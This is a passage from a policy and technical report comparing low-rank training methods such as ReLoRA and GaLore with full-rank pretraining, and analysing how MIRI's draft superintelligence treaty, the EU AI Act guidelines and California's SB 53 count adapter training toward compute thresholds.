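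The widening gap may have little to do with size itself. Weiss and colleagues point out that ReLoRA hardly restricted the smaller model, where it trained 10.1 million of 11.7 million parameters, compared with 40.2 million of 66.2 million in the larger one. The rank of 16 was also a sixth of the smaller model's width of 96 but only a twenty-fourth of the larger model's 384. Ten stages at that rank can change a matrix by a rank of at most 160, which is more than the smaller model needs for a full-rank change but less than half of what the larger one needs.

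Weiss and colleagues explain ReLoRA's weaker results partly by effective rank, defined as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. The team found that the effective rank of the weights fell and that ReLoRA's updates generally had a lower effective rank than ordinary gradients.

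Weiss and colleagues also blame the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. If it is 10ᵏ, solving equations with the matrix loses at least k digits of precision. Early in training, ReLoRA's updates had condition numbers high enough to lose up to eight more digits than ordinary updates. The team concludes that ReLoRA magnifies rounding errors and makes the model too sensitive to small differences in its input.

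This explanation is plausible but untested. ReLoRA's frozen weights have no gradients, so the team measured the adapter matrices and compared them with ordinary gradients, which are not quite the same thing. The count of lost digits is also only a rough guide, because training multiplies by matrices rather than solving equations with them. No run tested whether improving the rank or the condition number restores performance. Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Research*, suggest such experiments, including varying the rank during training or changing how often the adapters merge. Their team includes everyone who wrote the ReLoRA study, so the paper is not independent support.

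### Five low-rank methods at three sizes

Shivagunde and colleagues trained models of 60, 130 and 350 million weights on C4, with ordinary training and with five low-rank methods. The rank was 128 at the smallest size and 256 at the others, and the remaining settings came from each method's original paper. The last column of the table averages their reported scores for the finished 350-million-weight models on 11 tests.

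| Method | Perplexity, 60 million | Perplexity, 130 million | Perplexity, 350 million | Average test score, 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 | 42.0 |
| GaLore | 34.91 | 25.62 | 19.87 | 41.7 |
| Fira | 31.13 | 23.18 | 17.40 | 42.8 |
| CoLA | 33.47 | 25.79 | 19.58 | 43.4 |
| SLTrain | 35.71 | 26.48 | 20.64 | 42.8 |
| ReLoRA | 42.76 | 35.88 | 29.99 | 39.2 |

GaLore's perplexity was about 2% higher than that of full-rank training at every model size, and Fira beat GaLore each time. ReLoRA's perplexity was 25% higher than that of full-rank training at the smallest size, 43% at the middle size and 54% at the largest. Most of the researchers who ran these tests also helped create ReLoRA, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain its poor results.

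The test scores differ much less than the perplexities. CoLA has the highest average although Fira has the best perplexity, and ReLoRA beats Fira on BLiMP, 76.6 to 76.2. Most of these differences are small compared with the noise, since the standard error on one test is nearly 5 points. Only ReLoRA's average differs clearly from the others.

Like Weiss and colleagues, the team trained each model once, and all their models are far below 1 billion weights.

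### Similar perplexity, different weights

Shivagunde and colleagues also asked whether methods with similar perplexity produce similar models. Full-rank training produced the highest effective rank, and GaLore came close. GaLore also came closest to the full-rank pattern of singular values in the total change to the weights.

A second measure, the barrier between two solutions, shows whether two models lie in the same low-loss region. Researchers mix the weights of models A and B as (1 − β)A + βB and measure the loss as β goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest loss along the way minus the average loss of A and B. If both models have a loss of 3 and the worst mixture has a loss of 7, the barrier is 4.

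The loss barriers between methods ranged from about 2 to 8 and grew during training. An increase of 2 in the loss multiplies perplexity by about 7, so the worst mixtures were very poor models. The team left out CoLA because its layers have no equivalent weight matrix to mix. The barrier between each method and full-rank training was lowest for Fira and second lowest for ReLoRA, even though ReLoRA had by far the worst perplexity.

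It is hard to say how much of this separation comes from the methods, because barriers can also appear between two ordinary runs that start from different random numbers. The team ran each method only once, so it had no such pair to compare. The evidence from the models' activations is also unclear, because Shivagunde and colleagues name ReLoRA as the closest match to full-rank training in their results and conclusion, but GaLore in their abstract.

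### How much depends on tuning

A comparison like this is fair only if every method has suitable settings. In *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for good settings for each method separately, but could try only a few at 1 billion weights. They also trained the full-rank models with Stable-SPAM, a version of Adam that limits sudden large gradients and regularly clears its running averages.

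| Perplexity | 350 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rank, ordinary Adam | 18.76 | 16.52 |
| Full-rank, Stable-SPAM | 16.80 | 13.97 |
| Fira | 16.82 | 15.10 |
| SLTrain | 18.59 | 15.40 |
| GaLore | 19.37 | 15.57 |
| One adapter on a random base | 19.13 | 15.83 |
| Plain factorization | 21.77 | 18.22 |

At 350 million weights, the better optimizer lowered full-rank perplexity by 10%, the same margin by which Fira beat full-rank training in Shivagunde and colleagues' test. Fira may therefore have won only because the ordinary run had room for improvement. Glentis and colleagues could not reproduce Fira's published perplexity of 14.31 at 1 billion weights, because training diverged at the recommended learning rate. *LOST* reports a perplexity 3.5% below that of full-rank training at 1 billion weights, but its baseline may also have had room for improvement, since Stable-SPAM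 alone improved full-rank training by 15% at that size.

More surprisingly, a single adapter came close to GaLore. Glentis and colleagues froze a matrix of random numbers and trained one adapter beside it for the whole run, with no merging and no warm start. At 350 million weights, this reached 19.13. At the same size, Shivagunde and colleagues got 29.99 with ReLoRA, which should do at least as well because it can change the weights in more directions. Both teams used the same dataset and rank, so the difference most likely comes from the training settings. Shivagunde and colleagues took ReLoRA's settings from the original paper, where they were chosen for use after a warm start.

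Weiss and colleagues may have had a similar problem. They trained both ReLoRA models at a learning rate of 0.0003. Lialin and colleagues used 0.001 for ordinary training of their 60-million-weight model, and they advise using 1.5 to 2 times the ordinary rate for ReLoRA.

### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

The two later studies found that the gap between ReLoRA and full-rank training widened as models grew. This conflicts with Lialin and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that ReLoRA became more efficient with model size, which implies that the gap should narrow.

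Gurung and Campbell (2026), in *Bi-Phase Training*, tested ReLoRA at a larger scale. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP at full rank. With a rank of 256, ReLoRA's final perplexity was 6.8% higher than that of full-rank training. Its average score on nine tests was 51.3%, compared with 54.3% for full-rank training. They do not describe a warm start.

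The next table shows how much higher ReLoRA's perplexity was than that of full-rank training in each study, including an earlier test by Zhao and colleagues.

| Study | Warm start | 60 million | 130 million | 350 million | 500 million | 1 to 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lialin and colleagues | yes | 2% | 6% | 4% | – | 3% |
| Shivagunde and colleagues | no | 25% | 43% | 54% | – | – |
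| Zhao and colleagues | no | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| Gurung and Campbell | none described | – | – | – | 2% | 7% |

Results differ much more between studies than between model sizes within a study, apart from the steep rise in Shivagunde and colleagues' results. Gurung and Campbell probably make ReLoRA look somewhat better than it is, because they did little tuning and trained the full-rank model at a learning rate of 0.0002, half of what Lialin and colleagues used for a model of similar size. Their two figures also come from runs of different lengths, 10 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

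A decisive experiment would train models at four or five sizes, the largest with at least several billion weights, and keep the rank a constant share of the width. It would tune the learning rate separately for each method and size, and repeat each run with different random seeds. It would also compare ReLoRA with no warm start, with a warm start of a fixed number of tokens, and with a warm start that takes a fixed share of the run. Comparing the last two would show whether longer runs need longer warm starts.

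The few tests on much larger models don't settle the question. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), merged rank-16 adapters failed on a model with 120 billion weights, though the technique had worked below 1 billion. The paper estimates that the updates needed a rank of about three quarters of the maximum, far above 16, so a higher rank might have done better. *GaLore 2* matched ordinary training at 7 billion weights, but GaLore is not an adapter method. Kim and Kwak also tested models of up to 7 billion weights, but mainly to compare low-rank methods with one another.

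No frontier developer is publicly known to pretrain its leading models with merged adapters or GaLore. Most of the *GaLore 2* team worked at Meta, but their run was a research experiment. Leading developers publish little about how they train, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none of them uses these methods.

### What the rankings mean for an exemption

In Shivagunde and colleagues' comparison, the method most like adapter training did worst. The methods that matched or beat ordinary training look quite different from adapters. GaLore and Fira change every weight, and CoLA has no frozen base. If this pattern held generally, a drafter could exempt adapters on a fixed base with less worry, because the exemption would cover only a poor way to pretrain.

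The other tests make that hard to rely on. Glentis and colleagues' single adapter came within 2% of GaLore at 1 billion weights. Gurung and Campbell's method, Bi-Phase Training, did better than ReLoRA. On 100 billion tokens, Bi-Phase Training's perplexity was only 2.7% above that of full-rank training. The method has much the same form as ReLoRA, and its main addition is a trainable scaling factor for each row and column of the weight matrix. These factors strengthen or weaken directions the matrix already has, while the adapter supplies new ones.

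Both results depended on training a large share of the model. The single adapter and the fully trained layers together had 609 million parameters, 45% as many as the full model. Bi-Phase Training adjusted about a third of the model's weights, including the whole embedding layer. At the width of 2,048 used in both tests, a 1% cap on the trainable share would limit an adapter on a square matrix to a rank of about 10, compared with the 512 and 256 tested. The poor results at rank 16 suggest that such a cap would hurt quality badly, though nobody has tested it with well-tuned settings at this size. A drafter has better reason to rely on the cap than to assume that adapters are weak in general.

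Making up even a modest loss of quality takes extra training. In Lialin and colleagues' largest test, ReLoRA finished 30,000 steps with a perplexity of 17.27. The full-rank run had passed that level between 15,000 and 20,000 steps, so ReLoRA needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much text to reach the same perplexity. A developer would have little reason to accept the extra training unless the adapter stages didn't count toward a limit.

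### Traces in the finished weights

The measurements above suggest that an inspector might be able to tell from a finished model how its developer trained it. In Shivagunde and colleagues' models, the largest singular value was typically about 4 to 7 after full-rank training and about 3 after GaLore, while under Fira it peaked at around 40. When the team shifted the weights slightly in random directions, the loss rose 10 to 100 times as much in ReLoRA models as in the others.

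An inspector can find other traces only by comparing the trained weights with the starting weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest directions of fine-tuned weight matrices with those of the original model. They found that LoRA often added strong directions unlike any of the original ones, which they call intruder dimensions, and that full fine-tuning almost never did. An inspector with copies of the weights from before and after a ReLoRA stage could check the rank of the difference between them. But a developer who wanted to hide the method would have no reason to hand over those copies.

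None of this amounts to a forensic test yet. Shivagunde and colleagues compared each model with a full-rank model of the same size trained on the same data. An inspector would not have that second model. The learning rate, the data and the length of training may also change the singular values, and single runs don't show by how much. The ReLoRA models were also badly trained by the standard of the other tests, so their unusual sensitivity may come from poor settings and be absent in a well-tuned run.

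Traces can also disappear as models grow. At 60 million weights, the effect of a random shift depended on its direction far more in the full-rank model than in most of the low-rank ones. By 350 million weights, that difference had mostly disappeared. Nobody appears to have tried to identify the training method of unfamiliar models from their weights alone, so the rate of false accusations is unknown. A developer might also be able to blur the traces by ending with a short period of ordinary training, but this is also untested.

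## A draft treaty that defines training as optimizing parameters

In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published an example treaty to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines training so broadly that it covers every low-rank method, and it has no exemption for adapters. But its limits apply to each training run, and it does not specify when a series of jobs counts as one run.

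The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states and be the first members of its Executive Council, which oversees a technical body that administers the rules.

### Definitions and thresholds

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. Parameters are the numbers that determine how information passes through the network, such as its weights. The definition lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings.

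Pre-training is the run that first optimizes the parameters on large datasets, before any adaptation to a particular task or field. Post-training is any run after that. All training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training.

| Limit | Training compute | Rule for runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run in advance, get approval from US and Chinese inspectors and accept monitoring |
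| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Post-training is prohibited |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | All training is prohibited |

Scher and colleagues set the Strict Threshold slightly below the compute used for strong models of mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They expected models below this level to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. A run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

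The post-training limit deals with the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained above 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have public weights, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can restrict large modifications. The Monitored Threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless. Monitoring larger runs would also let the technical body see how far algorithms were improving despite the ban.

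The drafters' notes describe the post-training limit as a limit for models that predate the agreement, but the article applies to all post-training. Read literally, it would prohibit a developer who had pretrained a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP from adding a post-training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, even though the total is below 10²⁴.

### How the definition applies to low-rank methods

An adapter's two matrices help determine a layer's output, so they are parameters, and training them counts as a training run even if the base weights stay frozen. The definition also covers GaLore and Fira, which optimize the base weights; LoRA-the-Explorer, which optimizes an adapter on every worker; and factorized pretraining, which optimizes all the model's weights. Only merging an adapter into the base weights falls outside the definition, because merging optimizes nothing.

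The draft measures FLOP by the number of operations done, so a developer has to count the passes through the frozen weights as well as the adapter updates. The count is the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Rounding the frozen base to 4 or 8 bits, as LoQT does, therefore doesn't reduce the count.

Adapter training still uses up to a third less compute per token, but the extra text that ReLoRA needed to match full-rank training would cancel out that saving.

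### Where an adapter exemption could enter

Article IV(4) lets the technical body grant carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Any member of the Executive Council can veto a carve-out. A carve-out can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the technical body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

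The named examples are all purposes, whereas adapter training is a method usable for any purpose. The power is still broad enough to cover it if the Director-General accepts that adapters change a model only slightly. Such a carve-out would be narrower than a full exemption, because developers would remain under oversight above 10²⁴ FLOP and would still have to report runs below that level that are presumed approved.

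There is also little need to exempt adapters. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model would reach the Monitored Threshold only after training on about 310 billion tokens, 31,000 times the 10 million used in an everyday job. The main practical reasons for an exemption are to spare hobbyists paperwork and to limit inspectors' workload, and the threshold already does both. An exemption would help only developers who train adapters on an enormous scale, and those are the developers the technical body has the most reason to watch.

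A change to the definitions could also create an exemption. Articles III and XIV let the technical body revise technical definitions without a formal amendment, again subject to veto. The body could also use this power to clarify that a chain of jobs is one run.

### One run or many

Under Article IV(3), developers may conduct runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval. A developer could divide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP into 101 equal jobs, each below that limit. If each job counts as a separate run, none of them needs approval, and the developer could keep adding jobs until the total was well past 10²⁴ FLOP. No article, note or appendix in the draft contains a rule for adding up the compute of separate runs.

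Parts of the text suggest the whole chain is a single run. The definition includes a hyperparameter search as a training run, even though a search consists of many separate trainings. The draft also describes pre-training as "the training run" that first optimizes a model's parameters, which could cover every job that contributes to that first optimization. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as limits on the "total operations used to train an AI".

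Other parts of the draft support counting each training job's compute separately. The draft divides a model's training into pre-training and post-training and sets a separate limit for post-training runs. It does not prevent a developer from following one post-training run of 9 × 10²² FLOP with another of the same size.

The first reading fits the drafters' purpose better, but a government accused of a violation could make a reasonable case for the second. The disagreement could be dangerous because, under Article II, members assume that unauthorized development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and Article XII allows them, as a last resort, to respond with sabotage or military force. The Executive Council rules on disputes, but it decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

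MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities, and cites Pistillo and Villalobos's paper on legal loopholes among other sources. Rules already in force have a related weakness. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators cannot independently check whether developers have used fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

A drafter could define a single run as all jobs that belong to a common plan. This would cover a developer that split up its own run, but inspectors would have to prove intent, and several companies that each trained one stage could deny having a plan. The drafter could instead combine jobs when one passes its optimizer state to the next. That would cover an ordinary run that a developer paused and resumed, but it could miss ReLoRA, which keeps little of that state.

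A cumulative count avoids both problems because it adds up all the training that contributed to a model's weights, whoever did it. For models that predate the agreement, the count would have to start when the agreement took effect, since many of them are already over 10²⁴ FLOP. The 10²³ limit could then be the total allowance for modifying each of these models. Hobbyists would rarely use it up, because that would take about 310,000 typical adapter jobs merged one after another. Record-keeping is a bigger obstacle, since most models on Hugging Face have no listed parent model.

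### The limit on unmonitored chips

The draft also limits computing hardware. Article V requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners may keep smaller clusters elsewhere, but may not network them into larger ones, rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The last restriction adds little here, because it depends on the same unclear definition. If each job in a chain is a permitted run, the chain is not prohibited training. The cap on chips slows the developer under either reading of the definition.

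Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about 730 days to reach 10²⁴. They assume that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so half its 8-bit peak equals its full rated 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Sixteen chips do 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second at that rate, which confirms both figures. A developer using 16-bit arithmetic at a more typical 40% of peak would need two and a half times as long.

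| Training compute | 8-bit at 50% of peak | 16-bit at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 183 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |

MIRI argues that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might detect it. This is a reasonable defense of the 10²⁴ limit, but not of the 10²³ limit on post-training. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could reach that limit in about ten weeks by running a chain of 11 jobs that each stay below the Monitored Threshold. That is enough compute to train adapters for a published 70-billion-weight model on about 360 billion tokens.

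Large monitored facilities are far faster. With 10,000 H100s at the drafters' assumed speed, a job of 10²² FLOP takes 17 minutes, and the chain of 101 jobs takes a little over a day. Article VII provides for continuous checks on how these facilities use their chips, which may include declarations of every workload. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of noticing the chain, but no clear rule for stopping it.

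### The 2026 change to the cluster definition

In April 2026, MIRI revised the definition of a cluster that needs monitoring. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could train one model on thousands of chips hidden in many small sites, each below the cap. The original definition already covered chips "networked to perform workloads together", even over slow connections, so it included chips training parallel adapters that exchange little data, as in LoRA-the-Explorer. But it was hard to enforce because the owner of any one site could deny that it belonged to a larger cluster.

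The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates from a simulation that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model at scattered sites and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

A memory limit restricts low-rank methods less than ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues estimate that ordinary training takes about 8 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a site with 1,280 GB could hold a model of at most 160 billion weights. A frozen base model stored in 16 bits takes 2 bytes per weight, which raises the maximum to about 640 billion. Both figures are too high in practice because they leave no room for intermediate results, and the second also ignores the adapters. Even so, a developer could fit a much larger model at each site by using adapters.

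The revision addresses training spread over many places but not over many jobs. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives the same three thresholds and the same cap of 16 H100s.

### Approved techniques and restricted research

Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI intends the list to keep out algorithms that researchers develop after the agreement takes effect. ReLoRA and GaLore already exist, so the technical body could approve them or leave them off the list to make large low-rank runs unlawful. But the list does not apply below 10²² FLOP. If the authorities count each job's compute separately, a developer can use an unapproved method throughout a chain of jobs that each stay below that threshold.

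Article VIII restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This probably doesn't cover ReLoRA or GaLore, which were designed to save memory. Research on LoRA-the-Explorer could fall under a separate restriction on distributed methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Neither restriction would do much to stop a developer from using a method that is already public. For example, a developer could keep each ReLoRA stage below 10²² FLOP by changing a setting, which would hardly count as research.

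### Objections to such low thresholds

The draft treaty's limits are far below the thresholds in current law, which are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, one reader warned that policymakers might dismiss anything lower than the existing thresholds, but suspected that those had been set for political feasibility rather than safety. One of the drafters agreed that the post's value lay in its focus on safety. Other proposed international agreements also have higher thresholds, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

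MIRI's main defense is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but developers can't measure that until they have trained the model, and by then it may be too late. They accept that a threshold set too low would sacrifice many of the benefits of AI.

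Better algorithms are another reason to start with a low threshold. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP did at the start. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Barnett, who helped draft the agreement, argues that governments would have to lower the threshold if developers became able to train dangerous models below it.

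But lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Another LessWrong reader argued that limits should depend on what authorities can police. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the training in 27 hours, and preventing it would be impractical. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds get lower. Satellites can reliably find facilities with about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. MIRI concedes that authorities probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, and says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring when choosing the thresholds.

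Lowering the Monitored Threshold to 10²¹ FLOP would place little burden on ordinary users of adapter training, because the threshold would still be about 3,000 times the compute of an everyday adapter job. A developer splitting up a large run would need ten times as many jobs, but each would still escape review unless a rule required adding their compute together.

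## European and Californian rules on further training

The European Union and California both have compute thresholds in force and rules on when further training of an existing model counts toward them. Developers above the thresholds have to document their models and report on risks and incidents, whereas the draft treaty would forbid large training runs. In both places, a developer that keeps training its own model has to count all of that training, whether or not it uses adapters. The rules are much weaker when a different company does the later training.

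### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

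A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

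A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

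| Original training compute | Limit if the modifier can find or estimate it | Limit if not |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The first row covers the 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A company could fine-tune all its weights on 5 trillion tokens, or train a rank-16 adapter on about 7.4 trillion, before becoming a provider. An everyday adapter job uses about 1/750,000 of the limit. A company that crossed the limit would have to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model posed a systemic risk, in which case the full systemic-risk duties would apply.

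Modifiers gain no advantage from not knowing how much compute was used to train the original model, because the limits that apply in that case are lower. But the one-third rule is very generous for the largest models. Someone modifying a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can use three times the compute at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk, without becoming a provider. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model, and it wanted to treat models of all sizes equally.

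### The original developer's later training

The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release.

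Suppose a developer trains a model in the ordinary way with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then runs 100 adapter stages of 8 × 10²² FLOP each and merges every adapter into the base. Each stage takes only 3.2% as much compute as the ordinary training, but all the stages count toward the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model passes the systemic-risk threshold in the 94th stage. The developer can't wait until then to notify the Commission, because the guidelines expect providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run starts and to give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

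The guidelines define a large pre-training run by its large amount of data and its purpose of building general capabilities, and do not mention how the developer divides the work. A developer who split the whole of pretraining into small jobs would therefore have a weak argument that no such run took place.

A developer that starts a new project from old weights must still count the compute used to train them toward the 10²⁵ threshold. The same applies to any weights it merged or averaged, which covers both ReLoRA's successive merges and the averaged adapters in LoRA-the-Explorer.

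### How the guidelines count adapter training

The passages on modification and training compute don't mention adapters or LoRA. They treat fine-tuning as one kind of modification, with no separate rule for any method. One of the two approved ways to estimate compute multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in a full forward and backward pass. That includes the passes through the frozen weights, so a rank-16 adapter counts for about two thirds as much as full training on the same text. Recomputing intermediate results to save memory doesn't count toward the total, and lower precision doesn't reduce it.

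The guidelines also let developers of some large language models use the 6-FLOP rule as a shortcut, but specify that it uses the total number of parameters. A developer therefore can't enter only the 0.78% of parameters that an adapter trains. For a rank-16 adapter, the shortcut gives a figure about 50% higher than the true one. The error is 33% of the estimate, slightly more than the 30% the guidelines allow, so a careful developer would count the operations instead.

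The guidelines count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", so a company that kept its adapter separate could argue that its training doesn't count because the model's own parameters never changed. Legal scholar Philipp Hacker and management scholar Matthias Holweg give this argument slight support in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, where they write that a substantial modification generally involves changing the model's internal parameters. But they also list adapters and LoRA as forms of fine-tuning, and an adapter's numbers are parameters of the modified model in any ordinary sense. The argument fails completely once the company merges the adapter into the model, because merging changes the model's own parameters.

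### Whether successive modifications add up

The guidelines do not specify whether to add successive modifications together. Suppose that a second, independent company runs the 100 adapter stages on the model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit above which it would become a provider is 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If each stage counts as a separate modification, each is far below the limit and the company never becomes a provider, even though it did three quarters of the training. If the stages are counted together, it crosses the limit in the 11th.

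The wording of the guidelines gives some support to counting each stage separately. They compare the compute used for "the modification" with that of the original model, and they do not require the modifier to include earlier modifications. They call for a cumulative count elsewhere, but only to decide whether a model poses a systemic risk.

The case for adding the stages together is stronger when one company runs them all. A provider's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and the model this company releases differs from the original by all 100 stages. The one-third figure is also only an indicator of significant change, and the European Commission insists on assessing each case individually. The company could better resist adding the stages together if it released a new version after every stage, because it could then describe each release as a separate small modification.

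The case for adding the stages together is weaker when several companies do the training. If 100 companies each train one stage and publish the result for the next, each can truthfully report a small modification of someone else's model. The guidelines cover some joint projects, since work done on the original provider's behalf counts as that provider's own, and when a consortium has a model built for it and places it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. These rules would probably cover 256 companies training adapters in parallel, because someone has to average the adapters and send out the new base model. Strangers who download one another's models from a public site would not be covered.

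The meaning of "the original model" in such a chain is also unclear. If each company can compare its own compute with the total used to train the model it received, the limit rises at every step. A company that adds just under a third multiplies the total by almost 4/3, so eight companies could increase it nearly tenfold without any of them becoming a provider. If they must all compare their compute with the first model's, the same increase takes 27 companies.

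When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the guidelines leave open who counts as the modifier, but suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. The original developer usually keeps that control, so it might count as the modifier instead of the company.

### A test that the Commission dropped

An earlier draft had a rule for chains of this kind. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, published the draft for comment in April 2025 as *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. A modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the combined compute of the original model and the modification exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. This would have applied only if the original model was not already in the systemic-risk class and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that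 model's training compute. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks of the combined model.

The final guidelines leave this test out. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. The second company would have had systemic-risk duties under the April draft, but under the July text it normally isn't a provider, because it used only 22% as much compute as the first. The rule on inherited weights would bring the total above 10²⁵, but it has no effect if nobody is the provider of the combined model.

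Hacker and Holweg praise the test in the April draft for preventing companies from escaping the systemic-risk duties by "fragmenting the development process across multiple actors". The draft was also stricter toward modifiers because its other limits, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for general-purpose models and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for those with systemic risk, did not rise with the size of the original run.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no changes to the treatment of modifiers. It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, apparently by mistake, since the Commission published the 10²³ threshold it describes on July 18, 2025. The thresholds could still change, since an internal Commission note listed a review of them among the priorities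 for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### California's count

In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have stopped pretraining just below the threshold and called the remaining training fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

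California's current law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a simpler rule. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model, according to the online copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also interprets the count as cumulative. The law sets no minimum share that fine-tuning must reach to count, and it doesn't exempt adapters.

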